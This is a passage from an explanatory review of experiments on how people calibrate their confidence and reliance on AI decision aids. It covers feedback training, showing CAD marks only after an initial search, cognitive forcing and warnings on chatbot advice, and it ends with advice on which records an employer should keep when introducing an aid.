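| Thinking the opposite | Better | Better | More complex and mentally demanding |
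| Betting | Better | No significant difference | No worse than control |
| Feedback | Better | Better | No worse than control, but takes longer |

The betting rules may explain why betting did not improve calibration. Participants won the amount they staked if they were right and lost it if they were wrong, so anyone who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong should have staked all 10 coins. The best bet was the same at 55% confidence as at 95%, so participants gained nothing by telling the two apart.

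People also judged their own calibration poorly. The control group was the worst calibrated, but its members rated their self-confidence as more appropriate than the thinking and feedback groups rated theirs. Asking users whether they feel well calibrated is therefore a poor way to choose between methods.

### Whether better calibration improved reliance

For their third study, Ma and colleagues chose feedback and reintroduced the AI, which now showed its confidence to all participants. Of the 117 participants, 57 had the feedback session first and 60 did not. Those who had feedback were better calibrated, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often followed the more confident judgment. They also under-relied on the AI less and made more accurate final decisions. The groups did not differ significantly in over-reliance or in accuracy on cases where people initially disagreed with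 the AI.

Much of the improvement probably came from people getting better at judging incomes. The feedback group had practised on 20 profiles with the right answers, while the other group had seen only a few demonstrations. Before seeing any advice, the feedback group was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and the advice did not significantly improve its accuracy. Higher initial accuracy also lowers under-reliance as Ma and colleagues define it, because people who start with the right answer don't need the AI to correct them. Initial skill has less effect on accuracy in cases where the person and the AI disagree, and accuracy in those cases did not improve. A control group that practised with the right answers but received no information about its confidence would help separate the effect of practice from the effect of that information.

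Following the more confident party also has a drawback. People with feedback made fewer errors when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but more errors when it did not. Even a well-calibrated AI produces many mismatches. In the first study's profiles, the AI was right on nine of ten high-confidence cases and six of ten low-confidence ones, so 7 of the 20 cases were mismatches, one where it was confident but wrong and six where it was unconfident but right.

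Later work has added little direct evidence that calibrating people's confidence improves their reliance. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that controlling people's self-confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%, but the researchers compared stock predictions that people had made with high and low confidence, without changing anyone's confidence. People accepted 27.9% of the AI's correct recommendations when confident and 41.2% when unsure, a relative increase of 47.6% in how often they accepted correct advice rather than in how often they were right.

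To get the full benefit, someone would also have to know in advance when the AI was right, and lower people's confidence only then. Unsure people accepted more wrong recommendations too (43.2%, compared with 20.9%). If lowering everyone's confidence had the effect these figures suggest, it would improve decisions only when the AI was right in more than about 63% of disagreements.

In the experiment by Li and colleagues on displayed confidence, among the 90 participants who used the AI as an adviser, those with poorer calibration had more under-reliance but less over-reliance. Most participants were overconfident, and overconfident people reject more advice, both correct and incorrect. Correcting their overconfidence should therefore reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. That would probably still have been worthwhile here, because the AI was right 80% of the time and people working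 alone about 64%.

A more recent experiment, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), found that people can learn calibration from an AI's example. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They trained on 100 images with the right answers, practised with a 94%-accurate AI and were then tested alone. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were less extreme than its accuracy justified. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were more extreme, and a third saw only the AI's answers.

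Only the group shown cautious probabilities became better calibrated; its expected calibration error fell by 4.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in every group, so the cautious group seems mainly to have learned to give less extreme ratings. The experiment didn't test whether they then used an aid better. Showing cautious probabilities might even increase under-reliance while the AI is present, because it makes a 94%-accurate system look less reliable than it is.

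### Feedback on the person, the aid and the pair

Feedback can cover a person's own accuracy, the aid's accuracy or the accuracy of their joint decisions. On a yes-or-no question, people who learn the right answer can work out all three if they remember what they and the aid said. The type of feedback matters when there are more options or people see only a total score. For example, a joint score of 80% doesn't show whether the person or the aid made most of the mistakes.

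Feedback on people's own accuracy can backfire if it doesn't also correct what they believe about the aid. In He and colleagues' tutorial, people who had underrated themselves learned that they were better than they had thought and then relied on the AI less well. Wiczorek and Meyer's feedback on joint decisions helped only the students who had the better aid.

Legler, Langer and colleagues (2025) studied people working with an industrial robot and combined a feedback system with harmless simulated failures. People without these measures tended to trust the robot too much and disregard its failures. The results suggest that showing people safe failures can correct excessive trust, but it is hard to tell which measure helped because the two were combined. It is also unclear whether people became too cautious when the robot was working properly.

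Li and colleagues gave some participants all three kinds of feedback after each decision. When these participants later worked alone, their self-confidence was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start, whereas the self-confidence of participants who got no feedback was. Feedback can therefore protect users' self-confidence from an aid's influence, which is useful when the aid is much more accurate than the user.

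Feedback may be especially useful when an aid changes over time, because people's early impressions of it go out of date. In Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment, trust kept falling even as the aid improved. A blog post about that research, *most people dont trust automation*, suggests that people may have dismissed the aid early and stopped checking it, and that a lack of direct feedback contributed. In 2025, Holland and Neyedli studied how performance feedback affects trust and self-confidence when an aid's reliability changes. Measuring trust and self-confidence doesn't show whether people rely on the aid appropriately, so a test of feedback as a remedy would also need to count how often they follow the aid when it is wrong and reject it when it is right.

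Few experiments compare different kinds of feedback directly. *Feedback on system or operator performance* (Sarter and Lu, 2019) compared feedback on the aid with feedback on the operator, but each group had only ten people, so the study could reliably detect only large differences. A larger trial could randomly assign people to see their own score, the aid's score, the joint score or all three, then measure reliance after the feedback stops.

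### Showing the advice later

Seeing an aid's answer before looking at a case may affect where people look and what they notice. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether showing the advice later would help. People with no training in reading mammograms searched 1,000 images in each condition, 10% of which contained a cancer. Software marks were in the right place for 60% of the cancers and in the wrong place for 20%, and the other 20% had no mark. A quarter of the healthy images also had a mark.

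In one experiment, 20 people searched images for cancer under two conditions. In one, the marks appeared together with the image. In the other, people searched and answered first, then always saw the marks and answered again. Searching first cut missed cancers from 29% to 21%, with no significant difference in false alarms.

Searching first helped mainly on images where the mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was correct, people who had searched first missed more cancers (11%, compared with 6%). Kunar suggests that they had already committed to an answer and so dismissed some correct marks. Searching first therefore reduced over-reliance on wrong marks but increased under-reliance on correct ones. The net effect was beneficial with this software, but more accurate software would produce more correct marks, which are the cases where searching first did harm.

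It is also unclear why misses fell. Sensitivity (d′) did not differ overall between the two conditions, and if people had just become more willing to report a cancer, false alarms should have risen. Kunar calls this pattern puzzling. Participants spent about half a second on their second look, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first, so they probably did not search the image carefully a second time.

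The US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to read each image before seeing the software's marks. Some researchers worry that this makes the first search less thorough, since readers know the software will check it, and one eye-tracking study found that people looked at less of the image. Kunar's results suggest that the benefits can outweigh this drawback. But cancers appear in fewer than 1% of real screening images, and trained radiologists may respond differently.

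Making the marks optional worked less well. In another of Kunar's experiments, participants searched first and could then ask to see the marks, which they did on only 34% of trials. They were not significantly more likely to ask when the image contained a cancer, so they weren't using the marks where they most needed them. Compared with seeing the marks immediately, the choice lowered false alarms from 30% to 17% but raised misses from 26% to 32%. In screening, where a missed cancer can be fatal, the increase in misses may outweigh the drop in false alarms.

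### Making people think before they accept

Explanations often make an aid's answers more convincing without helping people spot its mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people were right about 50% of the time after seeing an AI's prediction, although they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Adding explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

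Cognitive forcing is a more direct approach that interrupts quick acceptance so that people have to think about the case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make themselves consider alternatives.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing versions of an AI aid in a study of 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI gave suggestions with explanations and was right 75% of the time. In the forcing versions, people had to click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it or wait 30 seconds for it. In the comparison versions, the suggestion appeared immediately.

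| Identifying the ingredient | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but people were about as accurate overall as those who saw the suggestion immediately. The averages imply that they did worse when the AI was right, answering about 67% of those questions correctly, compared with 72% without forcing. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the gain from reduced over-reliance. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI.

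People found the forcing versions more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so user satisfaction would be a poor basis for choosing a version.

Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing may mainly help people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, these people became significantly better at the whole task, while the improvement for others was not significant. But the evidence for unequal benefits is weak, because both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ.

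Later tests have had mixed results. In an experiment reported in *AI Watchdog*, 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and none of three forcing methods reduced the bias from AI recommendations. Forcing may help only if people have some way to find the right answer themselves. People can often see which ingredient on a plate contains the most carbohydrate, but a risk of violence is harder to check.

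Chatbots pose a similar problem. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions and count the contents of jars in two photographs. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. Some saw the ordinary advice, while others saw it with a warning to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or rewritten as guidance that didn't state the answer.

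The changes reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more useful advice. Only the warning improved reliance overall, and only on the logic questions. Guidance without an answer helped people keep their own good answers but took significantly longer to use. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose well. The study used only two questions of each kind, so the results may depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

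Everyone in this experiment, including the comparison group, answered before seeing the advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. The results therefore show what these changes add for people who have already committed to an answer. A warning might do more for people who read the advice before answering.

### What to record when introducing an aid

These trials suggest that an employer can't tell whether people are using an aid well from their satisfaction, their trust or how often they follow it. Ma and colleagues recommend collecting users' own predictions and confidence in a test phase before the aid goes into use, and continuing to look for mismatches as the system develops. Five records for each case make this possible:

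| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The person's answer before advice | Whether the aid changed a right answer or corrected a wrong one |
| Their confidence in that answer | Whether they can tell which of their answers need help |
| The aid's answer, with any confidence it displayed | How accurate the aid is on these cases, and where it disagrees with the person |
| The final answer | Whose judgement the person followed |
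| The outcome | Whether the person, the aid and the final decision were right |

Without the first answer, an employer who sees under-reliance fall can't tell whether people are using the aid better or have become more skilled. Ma's third study had the same problem. The confidence rating helps identify the right remedy. If people are as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, lowering everyone's confidence will make them defer to the aid more often, but not more selectively.

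Outcomes are the hardest data to collect without bias. In cancer screening, doctors usually do further tests only on the women they recall, so a cancer that both the reader and the software missed may go undetected for years. An employer who checks only disputed cases will likewise miss the errors that the person and the aid share, and will overestimate the accuracy of both. Checking a random sample of all cases, including those where the two agreed, avoids this.

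Asking people to answer before they see the advice is also an intervention. Buçinca and colleagues tested it as one of their forcing methods. If people normally see the advice immediately, the behaviour recorded when they answer first may differ from their usual behaviour. An employer could ask for first answers on a random share of cases and compare joint accuracy on those cases with the rest. That would show whether answering first helps, and would save time on the other cases.

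The records also need to cover enough cases. If a person is right 60% of the time and an aid with independent errors is right 80% of the time, the person will be right and the aid wrong in only 12% of yes-or-no cases. Estimating how often the aid leads the person to abandon a right answer in these cases, to within about 10 percentage points, takes roughly 100 of them, or more than 800 cases in total. An office that handles 50 cases a month would need about 17 months to collect that many. It could get an earlier estimate by giving staff old cases with known outcomes, though they may be more careful when they know it is a test.
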